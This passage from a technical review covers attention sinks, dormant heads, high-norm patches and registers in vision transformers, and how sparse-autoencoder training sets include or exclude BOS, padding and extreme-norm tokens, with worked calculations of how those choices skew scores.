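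They applied this to 11 BERT- and RoBERTa-type models and two small causal models, GPT-2 and OPT. They measured how much a component changes the map as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it. The feed-forward block changed the map by an average of 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The steps after the block undid much of this change, because the residual stream adds back a larger, unaltered vector and normalization shrinks the entries where the block's output is largest.

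The change also depends on very few channels. When the researchers ignored the 1% of channels that normalization shrinks most (about eight of 768), the averages fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. A contribution map corrects for short value vectors, but outlier channels can still dominate it.

### The direction of the sink's value vector

Length alone does not show whether a token adds to the output or cancels part of it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by defining a token's contribution as

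c = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(v, o)

where v is the token's value vector, mapped back to the size of the residual stream, and o is the output. The contributions add up to 1, and a negative one means that the token works against the output.

In the three-token example, suppose the first token's value vector is (−0.1, 0) instead of (0, 0.1). Its length is the same, so the 2020 measure would not change. But the output is now (0.07, 0), and the contributions are −1.29, 1.71 and 0.57, so the sink cancels more than half of what the other two tokens add.

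The value vectors of real sinks oppose those of other tokens more weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the first token's value vector and those of later tokens. The later tokens' value vectors had a similarity of about 0.2 to each other. Mudarisov and colleagues found similarities of −0.1 to −0.2 for the sink in all five of their models.

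Cunningham and Cirone also measured how well attention weights predict contributions in Llama-3.1-8B. The weight alone explained 44.9% of the variance for later tokens but only 7.9% for the first token, where length and direction without the weight explained 72.5%. Length and direction are not fully separate from the weight, because both are measured relative to an output that itself depends on attention.

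They conclude that sinks actively suppress information. As evidence, they report that the model became steadily worse at predicting text as they shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30. This shows that the model depends on the vector, but not that the vector carries information about the text. A model can also depend on a constant vector if its later layers have adapted to it.

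Their second argument concerns the length of a head's output, which they approximate as

‖o‖² ≈ α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

Here α is the attention on the sink, s is the length of the sink's value vector, κ is the typical length of the other value vectors, and γ is their average dot product with the sink's. They point out that the output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all the attention, and attribute this to the opposing direction. With s = 0.2, κ = 1 and a cosine of −0.2, the output is shortest at α = 0.93, where its length is 0.185, compared with 0.200 at α = 1, so the opposing direction makes little difference here. A perpendicular sink would also have its minimum below full attention, at α = 0.96, because this happens whenever γ is smaller than s².

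*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that only sinks with long value vectors have much influence on the model's computation. A count of sinks based on attention weights would not distinguish these from other sinks.

### Dormant heads

A head that puts most of its attention on a sink may appear to do nothing. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call such a head dormant in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, and they find that the same head can be dormant on one text and active on another.

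In the first experiment, a one-layer model was trained on sequences in which the next character usually depended only on the current one. After any of three trigger characters, the model instead had to repeat the character before the trigger. The model's single attention head attended to that character at the triggers and to the BOS token everywhere else.

One head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends to the BOS token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. Someone who tested only Wikipedia text would have classified the head as useless.

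Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 models. They selected heads separately for each input and set their outputs to zero while the model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The table lists the largest share of heads they could zero out while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

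| Model | Selected by attention to the first token | Selected by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The right-hand column has a built-in advantage because it takes the best of 11 scores for each model. The same score came first in eight of the 14 models, so the advantage is probably modest. That score is the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in the same layer.

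Four OLMo-2 models account for more than half of the total difference. Without them, the average gap falls from 7.6 to 4.4 percentage points. These models may have few strong first-token sinks. The researchers had to lower the attention threshold to 0.077 to select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, which means most heads gave the first token less than 8% of their attention. The base model also lacks massive activations, as described earlier.

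On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the threshold for selecting 15% of heads in the same model was 0.265. Text length may explain part of the difference, because the MMLU prompts included five worked examples and the PIQA prompts had none. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 18% over a 20-token text, but less than 1% over a 1,000-token text. The thresholds for output length varied much less, at 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA.

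In models with strong sinks, attention to the BOS token can still help identify heads that matter little to performance. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. Removing heads with high BOS attention hardly affected MMLU accuracy, except in Llama's early layers, where some of these heads did matter.

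When Sok and colleagues used this criterion to prune 12.5% of Gemma-3-4B's attention heads, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. Pruning 25% of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 63.1%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6. A standard pruning method based on weights and activations lowered accuracy further, to 57.2%, but raised perplexity only to 10.8. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their attention on MMLU questions, so some of the pruned heads may have been active on ordinary prose.

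Mudarisov and colleagues classify heads by contribution instead of attention weight. For each head, they find the source position that most often contributes the most to the output at the end of a text. They call the head a Retriever if that position is the current token, a Mixer if it is the sink, and a Reset head if no position stands out. Retrievers made up 5.8% to 17.2% of heads, and the most common type was either Mixer or Reset, depending on the model. The shares differed by less than five percentage points between two text collections, but both collections are mainly prose, so the comparison does not test for the kind of switching that Guo and colleagues found between prose and code.

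A "dormant" head may contribute almost nothing to the current model but could still become useful with further training. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) argues that removing such heads wastes capacity, and reports that resetting their weights and training them for a few minutes restores functional attention.

### High-norm patches in vision transformers

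A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches and treats each patch as a token. It normally has no causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that some patches acquire unusually long vectors. They found these patches, which make attention maps noisy, in models trained with labels and in models trained without them.

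These high-norm patches lie mainly in background areas that contain little information, not at the image borders, so excluding edge patches does not remove them. In a 16×16 grid, dropping the outer ring would discard 60 of the 256 patches, most of them probably ordinary, and keep any high-norm patch in the interior.

Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses these patches for internal computation. Later studies describe them as holding information about the whole image, such as what kind of object it shows. Attention to them can therefore mislead in a different way from attention to a first token in text. The model may be using information from the patch, but that information is not about the part of the image the patch covers.

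Darcet and colleagues addressed the problem by training models with register tokens, extra learned tokens that do not correspond to any patch. The registers took over the role of the high-norm patches, and the feature and attention maps became smoother. The models also set a new record on tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image.

Registers also made larger models usable for unsupervised object discovery, which locates objects without labelled examples. Such methods typically look for groups of patches with similar vectors. The high-norm patches probably interfered because a background patch that holds information about the whole image no longer resembles its neighbours.

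High-norm patches also occur in small models. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* found them in the small version of DeiT-III, an image classifier. How common they are is harder to compare across models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts a patch as high-norm if its vector is among the longest 2% for that model. By this definition, every model has the same share of outliers, even if its longest vectors are only slightly longer than the rest. A fair comparison would also need to report how much longer the vectors in that 2% are than a typical vector.

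#### Registers without retraining

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm patch vectors in models such as CLIP and DINOv2 to a small number of neurons. By changing these neurons' activations, they could move the high-norm vectors to randomly chosen patches or to an empty token added to the input of a trained model. In the second case, no outliers remained among the image patches, and the resulting maps were about as good as those from models trained with registers.

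The added token also held information about the whole image. Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on it that scored 84.5, 99.1 and 93.0 in three tests, compared with 83.1, 99.2 and 93.0 for a trained register. Since the long vectors can be moved to any patch, their usual location appears to reflect which patches the model can do without, rather than anything it needs from that part of the image.

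Some current models use registers for more than cleaning up attention maps. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images or video frames together, gives each frame its own registers and uses them to exchange information between frames. Earlier models often discarded their registers after the last layer, but *VGGT-Ω* uses them in later tasks. In such a model, a large attention weight on a register likely means that the model is using information from it.

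### Sinks in vision-language models

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and processes them together with text. Its attention sinks include the BOS token and some image tokens. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) describes two lines of research on these sinks. Some studies find visual sinks on tokens that contain little information and treat attention to them as wasted. Others suggest that sinks can carry information about the whole input and influence the answer.

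The causal mask keeps information about the image and the question out of the BOS token's vector, which settles much of the dispute for that token. Image tokens, however, can attend to earlier tokens, and the vision transformer that produced them has usually already mixed information from the entire image. A high-norm patch could carry that information into the language model, so visual sinks may be informative even though the BOS token is not.

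Zhu and colleagues tested whether the BOS token could be made to carry information. While the model processed the prompt, they let this token attend to the whole image and question in one layer, without retraining. The table lists average accuracy on four sets of questions about images. All the methods prompt the model to reason step by step.

| Model | No intervention | Rescaled attention to the first token | Features added to the sink | BOS token reads the prompt |
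|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.3% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.0% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.7% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 73.9% |

Letting the BOS token attend to the prompt raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, roughly the size of the reported standard deviations. Accuracy rose in all four models, whereas the two other interventions reduced it in three of them. OutRo, an earlier method, also relaxed the mask at sinks, but its developers found that this step alone brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound.

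The experiment shows that later tokens can use information placed in the BOS token, but not that sinks in unaltered models contain any. Adding this information also made the BOS token a weaker sink and increased attention to image and question tokens, as one would expect if sinks depend on a nearly constant key.

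## What published code and papers sample and exclude

Many researchers exclude boundary positions from their samples, usually reporting this in one sentence of the methods section and often without giving a reason or a number. Published code can show what they excluded, though only for the released version. The details matter because a single index or token type can determine whether a sample includes thousands of boundary vectors.

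### The Activation Atlas and its notebook

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* samples a million vectors and excludes the edge because of boundary effects, but it does not give the width of the excluded edge or the size of those effects. A companion notebook that reproduces the atlas for ten layers of InceptionV1 contains sampling code.

The notebook resizes each image to 224×224 pixels and runs it through the network. For a feature map with n rows, numbered 0 to n − 1, it picks a random row from 1 to n − 1, and it picks a column the same way. The sample therefore excludes the first row and column but can include the last ones. This is probably an oversight, because according to a comment in the code, the sample leaves out the edges. The code sets the random-number function's upper limit to n, and the function never returns that limit. An upper limit of n − 1 would have excluded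 all four edges.

On a 14×14 map, the code chooses among 13 × 13 = 169 positions. The last row and the last column each contain 13 of these and share a corner, so 25 are on the border. On a 7×7 map, the code chooses among 36 positions, and 11 are on the border. The last column of the table gives the expected number of border vectors in a sample of a million.

| Feature map | On the border, all positions | On the border, notebook's rule | Border vectors per million |
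|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 108 of 784 (13.8%) | 53 of 729 (7.3%) | 73,000 |
| 14×14 | 52 of 196 (26.5%) | 25 of 169 (14.8%) | 148,000 |
| 7×7 | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 11 of 36 (30.6%) | 306,000 |

The problem is largest in the deepest layers, where the maps are smallest. Skipping all four edges of a 7×7 map would leave only 25 of its 49 positions, and the padding would still disturb some of those because its effect spreads inwards with depth.

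The published atlas may not contain border vectors, since the original run may have used different code, but anyone who builds a new atlas with the notebook will include them. The atlas groups similar vectors before averaging them, so a strong artifact could fill whole cells of the grid, while a weak one would only shift the averages slightly. Running the notebook with the corrected limit would show which happens.

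### Sampling by vector length in vision models

Later work on the same network chose positions by activation size. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers, using ten positions from each image. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to activation size to save computation. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five middle layers and took only the ten positions with the longest activation vectors in each image, also to save computation. Neither paper mentions a rule for positions near the edge.

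Sampling by length could favour boundary artifacts if padding makes border vectors longer. Suppose the border vectors in a 14×14 map are 1.5 times as long as the interior ones. Uniform sampling would take 26.5% of its vectors from the border, and sampling in proportion to length would take 35.1%. The ten longest vectors could all come from the border, because they make up only 5% of the map's 196 positions.

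Padding can also make border vectors shorter, since zeros lower the output of any kernel whose weights are mostly positive. Sampling by length would then unintentionally select fewer border positions. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found padding detectors in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), but this doesn't establish whether the whole vector gets longer or shorter at the border. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports where the sampled positions lie, so no one has shown that border artifacts affected their results.

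In one layer, several of Bozoukov's features respond to animals on a particular side of the picture or facing a particular way, and a feature in the next layer responds to animals near the bottom. Padding could supply the position information that such features need. The composition of the photographs could also explain these responses, because animals that face left may tend to stand on one side of the frame. Moving the same animal across an image without turning it would help distinguish these explanations.

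Excluding the edges would be less useful in a vision transformer, where the longest vectors often lie in the interior. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on one such model, DINOv2, leaving out the classification and register tokens but keeping all 256 image patches. The longest patch vector in their sample was 57 times the median length. They kept such vectors because they wanted to measure how extreme activations affect SAEs.

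### Language models: rules based on token type

The largest public collections of SAEs for language models mostly exclude special tokens. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens when collecting activations.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B for *Llama Scope*. They truncated each document to 1,024 tokens, prepended Llama's begin-of-text (BOS) token, and excluded the activations of begin-of-text and end-of-text tokens from training. The model thus received its usual input, but the training sample did not include the extreme vector at position 0.

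*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses almost the same procedure for Gemma-2-2B. It adds a BOS token to each document, then excludes BOS and padding positions. Adding the token avoids the impairment that *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* measured when this model ran without one.

These rules exclude tokens by type rather than position, so they drop position 0 only when it holds a special token. Many researchers join documents and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so most blocks start in the middle of a document. Unless the software adds a BOS token to each block, these rules keep the vector at position 0 in those blocks.

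*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) names Gemma Scope and Llama Scope as examples of training on such blocks. But He and colleagues, who developed Llama Scope, describe cutting each document separately, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Other researchers' summaries are therefore a weak basis for deciding which positions a sample contains.

#### Why a few tokens affect the training settings

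In sequences of 1,024 tokens, the BOS token makes up only 0.1% of the sample. It can still affect how an SAE trains on all the other tokens. Lieberum and colleagues divide all vectors by one fixed number so that their average squared length is 1. Suppose ordinary vectors have length 1 and the BOS vector has length 100. With the BOS token included, the average squared length is

(10,000 + 1,023)/1,024 = 10.8

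Scaling this to 1 would shrink the squared length of an ordinary vector to 0.09. The SAE's loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active dictionary entry. If the penalty stayed the same, it would be almost 11 times as large relative to the errors on ordinary tokens, and the SAE would use fewer entries to describe those tokens.

He et al. scale by the average length instead of the average squared length. In the same example, the BOS token would raise that average only from 1 to 1.10. An extreme vector therefore affects this scaling much less, although it would still dominate the reconstruction error if it remained in the sample.

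Both groups also shuffle the activations before training, and Lieberum and colleagues do this in buckets of about a million. Shuffling separates correlated activations from the same document but does not change the share of the sample that comes from each position.

#### Chat models

Chat models wrap each message in a template of special tokens. To train SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues added the template's markers to ordinary documents and used every position except the prefix that opens the user's turn. This excludes the whole opening of the sequence, not only the BOS token. They left the prefix out because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

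*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to Gemma Scope for the Gemma 3 models. It largely keeps the earlier training method, describes only what changed and does not restate the token rule, so the old rule probably still applies to the base models. Delisle and Tan also list both Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope as excluding start, end and padding tokens.

McDougall and colleagues changed the procedure for chat models. They started from the base-model SAEs and trained them further on responses that the chat models had generated to real users' prompts. They do not say in the paper whether they skipped the user prefix again.

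### Filtering by norm

A norm filter removes unusually long vectors, whatever their token or position. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The Qwen team excluded activations with extremely large norms from the SAEs' training data and reports that these outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. It credits the practice to earlier work by Marks and colleagues. The description doesn't give the threshold or explain whether it depends on the layer, and it mentions no separate rule for BOS or padding tokens.

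Delisle and Tan tried to reconstruct the filter for Qwen3-8B by removing vectors longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. All three cutoffs removed 0.80% of the vectors in layer 7 and 0.82% in layer 18. Extreme vectors in these layers are evidently so much longer than ordinary ones that the cutoff hardly matters. The texts were up to 128 tokens long, and one token in 128 is 0.78%, so the filter removed about one token per text. This is consistent with the Qwen team's remark about the first token.

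The cutoff did matter in layer 30. Cutoffs of 5 and 10 times the median still removed 0.82% of the vectors, but a cutoff of 20 removed none. Without the original threshold, other researchers cannot tell whether the released SAE for this layer was trained on any extreme vectors.

A cutoff of ten times the median length can select different tokens depending on whether the mean vector is subtracted first, because the mean can contain part of an extreme vector. In the Qwen3-8B test, Delisle and Tan compared the lengths of the original vectors. In a separate experiment with their own SAEs, they subtracted the mean before removing training vectors longer than ten times the median.

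Some researchers rescale long vectors instead of removing them. According to Delisle and Tan, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalize each token's vector before encoding it. This keeps the first token from dominating the reconstruction error but leaves it in the sample.

### Keeping special tokens on purpose

For their main language-model SAEs, Delisle and Tan excluded padding tokens but kept any special tokens the tokenizer adds by default, so the samples differ between models. The default settings added a BOS token for Llama and Gemma, and they had to switch this off to test the models without it. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "default tokenization" alone whether a sample contains a BOS token.

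Li, Ye and colleagues trained SAEs on chat models using one conversation at a time instead of joined blocks. They included the template tokens, because these structure a conversation, and scored them separately. The abstract reports an error of 0.6468, compared with 5.1985 for a baseline. Both numbers are base-2 logarithms, so the errors themselves are 1.57 and 36.7. They cover only the special tokens in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but neither restriction appears in the abstract.

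That baseline was trained on general text, which presumably contained few chat-template tokens. A second baseline, trained on the same conversations as the new method but with them joined into blocks, had an error of 2.85. Most of the improvement in this example therefore came from training on conversations, and a much smaller part came from keeping them separate.

Special tokens were harder to reconstruct than other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their average error was about 20 times the overall average when the SAE was trained on blocks, and about five times when it was trained on separate conversations of at most 2,048 tokens. An evaluation that left out special tokens would miss the tokens these SAEs reconstruct worst.

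The first token of a chat prompt is usually a special token, so the special-token score may partly measure how well an SAE reconstructs the extreme vector at position 0. Scoring position 0 separately from later template tokens would help show how much it affects the result.

Li, Ye and colleagues trained their SAEs with SAELens, an open-source library, and added custom code. Custom code can override the library's defaults, so readers cannot tell from the library alone which tokens they used.

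### The rules compared

The table covers the language-model SAEs discussed above. "Not stated" refers to the description of the training data.

| SAEs | BOS or first token | Other special tokens | Padding tokens | Norm filter | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, base models (Lieberum and colleagues) | BOS dropped | End-of-sequence dropped | Dropped | Not stated | Same tokens masked |
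| Gemma Scope, chat model (Lieberum and colleagues) | Whole user prefix dropped | Others kept | Not stated | None; large norms are a reason for dropping the prefix | No mask given in the main text |
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Not restated; probably as in Gemma Scope | Same | Same | Not stated | Start, end and padding tokens masked |
| Llama Scope (He and colleagues) | BOS dropped | End-of-text dropped | Dropped, according to Delisle and Tan | Not stated | Rule given for training |
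| Qwen-Scope (*Qwen-Scope*) | No separate rule; norm filter removes many first tokens | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, threshold not stated | No reconstruction scores alongside the training details |
| Gemma-2-2B SAEs (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*) | BOS dropped | Not stated | Dropped | Not stated | Same rule for validation data |
| Chat-model SAEs (Li, Ye and colleagues) | No separate rule | Template tokens kept | Not stated | Not stated | All tokens, with special tokens also scored separately |
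| Main SAEs of Delisle and Tan | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Only in a separate experiment, at ten times the median | Padding dropped |

No row has a rule that drops position 0 regardless of the token there. The rule for the Gemma Scope chat model comes closest, since it removes a fixed prefix. The norm filter in Qwen-Scope removes many first tokens, but only those whose vector norms exceed an unknown threshold.

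### When evaluation uses a different sample

Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their base-model SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and masked the special tokens when they combined the results. For reconstruction error, this matches training, which also excluded those tokens. They also measured how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations, but they don't specify whether the BOS token's vector is replaced too. The mask only determines which tokens count towards the average. If the BOS vector is replaced, the SAE has to reconstruct a kind of vector it never saw in training, and any error can affect the predictions at later tokens through attention.

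The choice of tokens can raise or lower a score. A common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the mean vector. The table lists Delisle and Tan's results for the Qwen-Scope SAEs with 50 active entries, both including and excluding vectors more than ten times the median length.

| Layer of Qwen3-8B | FVU, all tokens | FVU, without extreme vectors |
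|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

In layer 7, the SAE looks useless when the sample includes every token, because its errors on the extreme vectors far outweigh its errors on the rest. In layers 18 and 30, it recovers most of the variance of the extreme vectors, so including them makes the SAE look better than it is on ordinary tokens. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the choice of tokens raised or lowered it.

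Text length has a similar effect. Delisle and Tan evaluated a released SAE for Pythia-160M on the same kind of text at different lengths. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 0.024 in chunks of 128 tokens, 0.063 in chunks of 512, and 0.119 in sequences of 2,049 tokens made by joining texts with end-of-sequence tokens. Short chunks contain a larger share of first tokens, whose large variance makes the FVU look small. Leaving out the first position raised the FVU for 128-token chunks from 0.024 to 0.040.

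When Delisle and Tan ignored the direction of greatest variance, the FVU stayed between 0.178 and 0.203 in all these tests. The fivefold difference in the ordinary score therefore mostly reflects how much of the variance lies along that direction, and is a poor measure of how well the SAE describes the rest.

Even if two groups drop the same tokens, they can score identical SAEs differently because they define explained variance differently. Lieberum and colleagues divide the error by the variance around the mean, while He and colleagues divide it by the total squared length of the vectors. Suppose the mean accounts for half of the total squared length, and the SAE leaves an error of 15% of the total. The first method gives 30% unexplained, or 70% explained, and the second gives 85% explained.

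#### Probing and position

Benchmarks that test whether an SAE's dictionary entries can classify texts must reduce each text to one set of numbers. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses the last non-padding token in each of 113 tasks, which avoids position 0 in any text longer than one token. Delisle and Tan average over up to 64 tokens in four tasks.

If the average includes the first token, text length can confound a probe just as it can a steering vector. Suppose a dictionary entry is active only at the first token, with strength 64. Its average is 1 in a text of 64 tokens and 3.2 in a text of 20. A classifier could use this entry to tell short texts from long ones, which would help it predict sentiment if negative reviews tended to be longer. The entry would then look informative about sentiment although it carries no information about the words.

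Even with special tokens masked, an average depends on which positions it covers. Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction error by position in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero at the start of the text and rose steeply over the first few tokens. It was nearly flat after about 100 tokens for SAEs trained on attention outputs, and levelled off more gradually for those trained on the residual stream. For SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. An SAE will therefore tend to have a lower average error on short prompts than on 1,024-token documents, even if both evaluations exclude the same token types.

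## What exclusion rules miss and what they throw away

Suppose a researcher wants to know the typical length of a layer's activation vectors and runs the text "The museum opens at nine. Entry is free." through a model. Each of the eight words and two periods is one token, and the software adds four padding tokens at the end. There is no BOS token, so "The" is at position 0. Suppose the vector for "The" has length 1,000, the vector for the first period has length 800, and the vector for the final period has length 12. The vectors for the padding tokens each have length 900, and those for the other seven words each have length 10.

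The numbers are invented, but the extreme first word and first period match the two-sentence example from Su and colleagues described earlier.

| Rule | Outliers removed | Outliers kept | Ordinary vectors lost | Mean length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All six | None | 392 |
| Drop position 0 | "The" | First period, padding | None | 345 |
| Drop special tokens | Padding | "The", first period | None | 188 |
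| Drop special tokens and punctuation | Padding, first period | "The" | Final period | 134 |
| Drop position 0, special tokens and punctuation | All six | None | Final period | 10 |
| Drop vectors over ten times the median length | All six | None | None | 10 |

Small changes to the input can make these rules fail. If the software puts padding tokens before the text, position 0 is a padding token and "The" moves to position 4, so a position rule has to count from the first real token. Adding a BOS token would let the special-token rule remove the outlier at position 0, but not the one at the first period.

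The norm rule does best in this example, but its cutoff depends on the sample. With ten padding tokens instead of four, the median norm would rise from 11 to 900 and the cutoff from 110 to 9,000, so the rule would remove nothing. Padding tokens therefore have to be removed before the median is computed.

A norm rule can also exclude different tokens in different layers. In Llama 2 7B, where the extreme vectors appear in layers 2 through 31, it would keep the first token in layer 1 and drop it in layer 10, so a comparison of the two layers would use different samples. Dropping a token from every layer if it is extreme in any of them avoids this, but also discards some ordinary vectors.

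### Padding effects beyond the outer ring

The simplest position rule for a convolutional network drops the outer ring of each feature map. In an n × n map, dropping r rings removes a fraction 1 − (1 − 2r/n)² of the positions.

| Feature map | One ring | Two rings | Three rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 14% | 27% | 38% |
| 14×14 | 27% | 49% | 67% |
| 7×7 | 49% | 82% | 98% |

The effect of padding spreads inwards with depth, so excluding only the outermost ring of positions is often not enough. But dropping three rings from a 7×7 map leaves a single position. In the deepest layers, excluding rings can't remove every affected position and still leave a useful sample.

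Some networks use dilated kernels, which have gaps between their weights and so spread the effect of padding faster. With a dilation factor of 12, the outer weights of a 3×3 kernel are 12 positions from its centre. If padding keeps the map the same size, one such layer uses padding to compute the outer 12 rings of positions.

Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues saw how far dilated kernels reach in DeepLab-V3, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. When they added a small pattern to a uniform image, one layer's average feature map had nine separate active areas, spaced exactly by the dilation factor. With an all-zero image, most of the layer's maps were constant, but several contained multiple lines. Dropping the same rings from every map would therefore discard usable values from most filters and could still leave lines in others.

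### Short contexts in SAE training

In a causal model, vectors near the start of a text depend on few tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that short token sequences are therefore heavily over-represented in SAE training. If every text begins with a BOS token, position 0 has only one possible vector. Position 1 has at most V possible vectors, where V is the vocabulary size, because its vector depends only on the BOS token and one other token. Position i has at most Vⁱ.

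In their GPT-2 experiments, they trained each SAE on about 300 million tokens in sequences of 256, or about 1.2 million sequences. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each possible vector at position 1 occurs 23 times on average, and the vector for a token that makes up 4% of the text occurs about 47,000 times. Position 2 has 2.5 billion possible vectors, most of which never occur, but a pair of tokens that makes up 0.2% of the text occurs there about 2,300 times.

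Dropping the BOS token removes only the most repetitive position. Dropping the next few positions too would not solve the problem, because positions 1 and 2 make up less than 1% of the sample. The larger effect comes from later positions, where a token's vector often still resembles the one it would have directly after a BOS token. Dooms and Wilhelm compared final-token vectors with the vectors of single tokens on their own. In every model and layer they tested, more than 20% were closest to the vector of the same token or a near-identical one. Common tokens are therefore over-represented throughout the text.

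They estimate that 35% to 45% of the entries in a widely used GPT-2 SAE mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Their remedy is to add a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary:

â = W f(a) + b + L(t)

Here a is the activation vector, â is its reconstruction, f(a) holds the strengths of the dictionary entries, W holds their directions, b is a constant, and L(t) is the learned vector for the current token t. Because L(t) accounts for the token itself, the dictionary only has to represent what the context adds.

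In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active entries. They also reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times faster, and fewer than 5% of their entries responded strongly to any single token. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing the activations with an ordinary SAE's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5% in layers 12, 16 and 20. SAEs with the token vectors raised it by 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. Dooms and Wilhelm trained the Pythia SAEs on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might change with longer training.

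The token vectors roughly double an SAE's memory use. For GPT-2, they outnumber the dictionary entries about four to one, so a fairer baseline would be an ordinary SAE with a dictionary large enough to use the same memory. The results show that a token's identity accounts for much of its activation vector. Separating the effect of early positions from that of common tokens would still require training another SAE without the early positions.

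### Dictionary entries that track position

Some SAE entries respond to position itself, and excluding the BOS token does not remove them. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) studied an SAE for the input to GPT-2's first layer. This input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so Chughtai and Lau could test every combination of the two up to the SAE's training length of 128 tokens. About 50 of the 24,576 entries responded to position. Most covered a range of positions, but each of the first few positions had at least one entry of its own, and these entries activated more strongly.

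Cutting texts short is also an exclusion rule, because it removes all later positions from the sample. When Chughtai and Lau applied the SAE beyond position 128, its error was larger than that of a random vector of similar length. Entries also responded to the wrong tokens. For example, one that normally detects arrows such as "->" activated on "leep". The failure may be limited to models with learned position vectors, because SAEs for Pythia, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys, do not seem to have it.

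The blog post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* averages SAE activations at each position in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The first token had an unusually high average. Even with that token excluded, the averages in the last layer rose and fell in about two cycles over the text. SAEs trained on normalized vectors showed two cycles in most layers and four in layers 1 to 3.

Setting the position vectors to zero or shuffling them removed the cycles, which suggests that the position vectors cause them, although both changes also made the model worse at predicting text. The SAEs were trained on shorter sequences than the plots cover, so the failure that Chughtai and Lau describe may also affect the later positions.

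Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs, whose training data excluded the BOS token. For each entry active on more than 10% of tokens, they measured how far the residual stream extends along the entry's direction. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they calculated the rank correlation of this value with the distance from the last period, from the last line break and from the start of the text.

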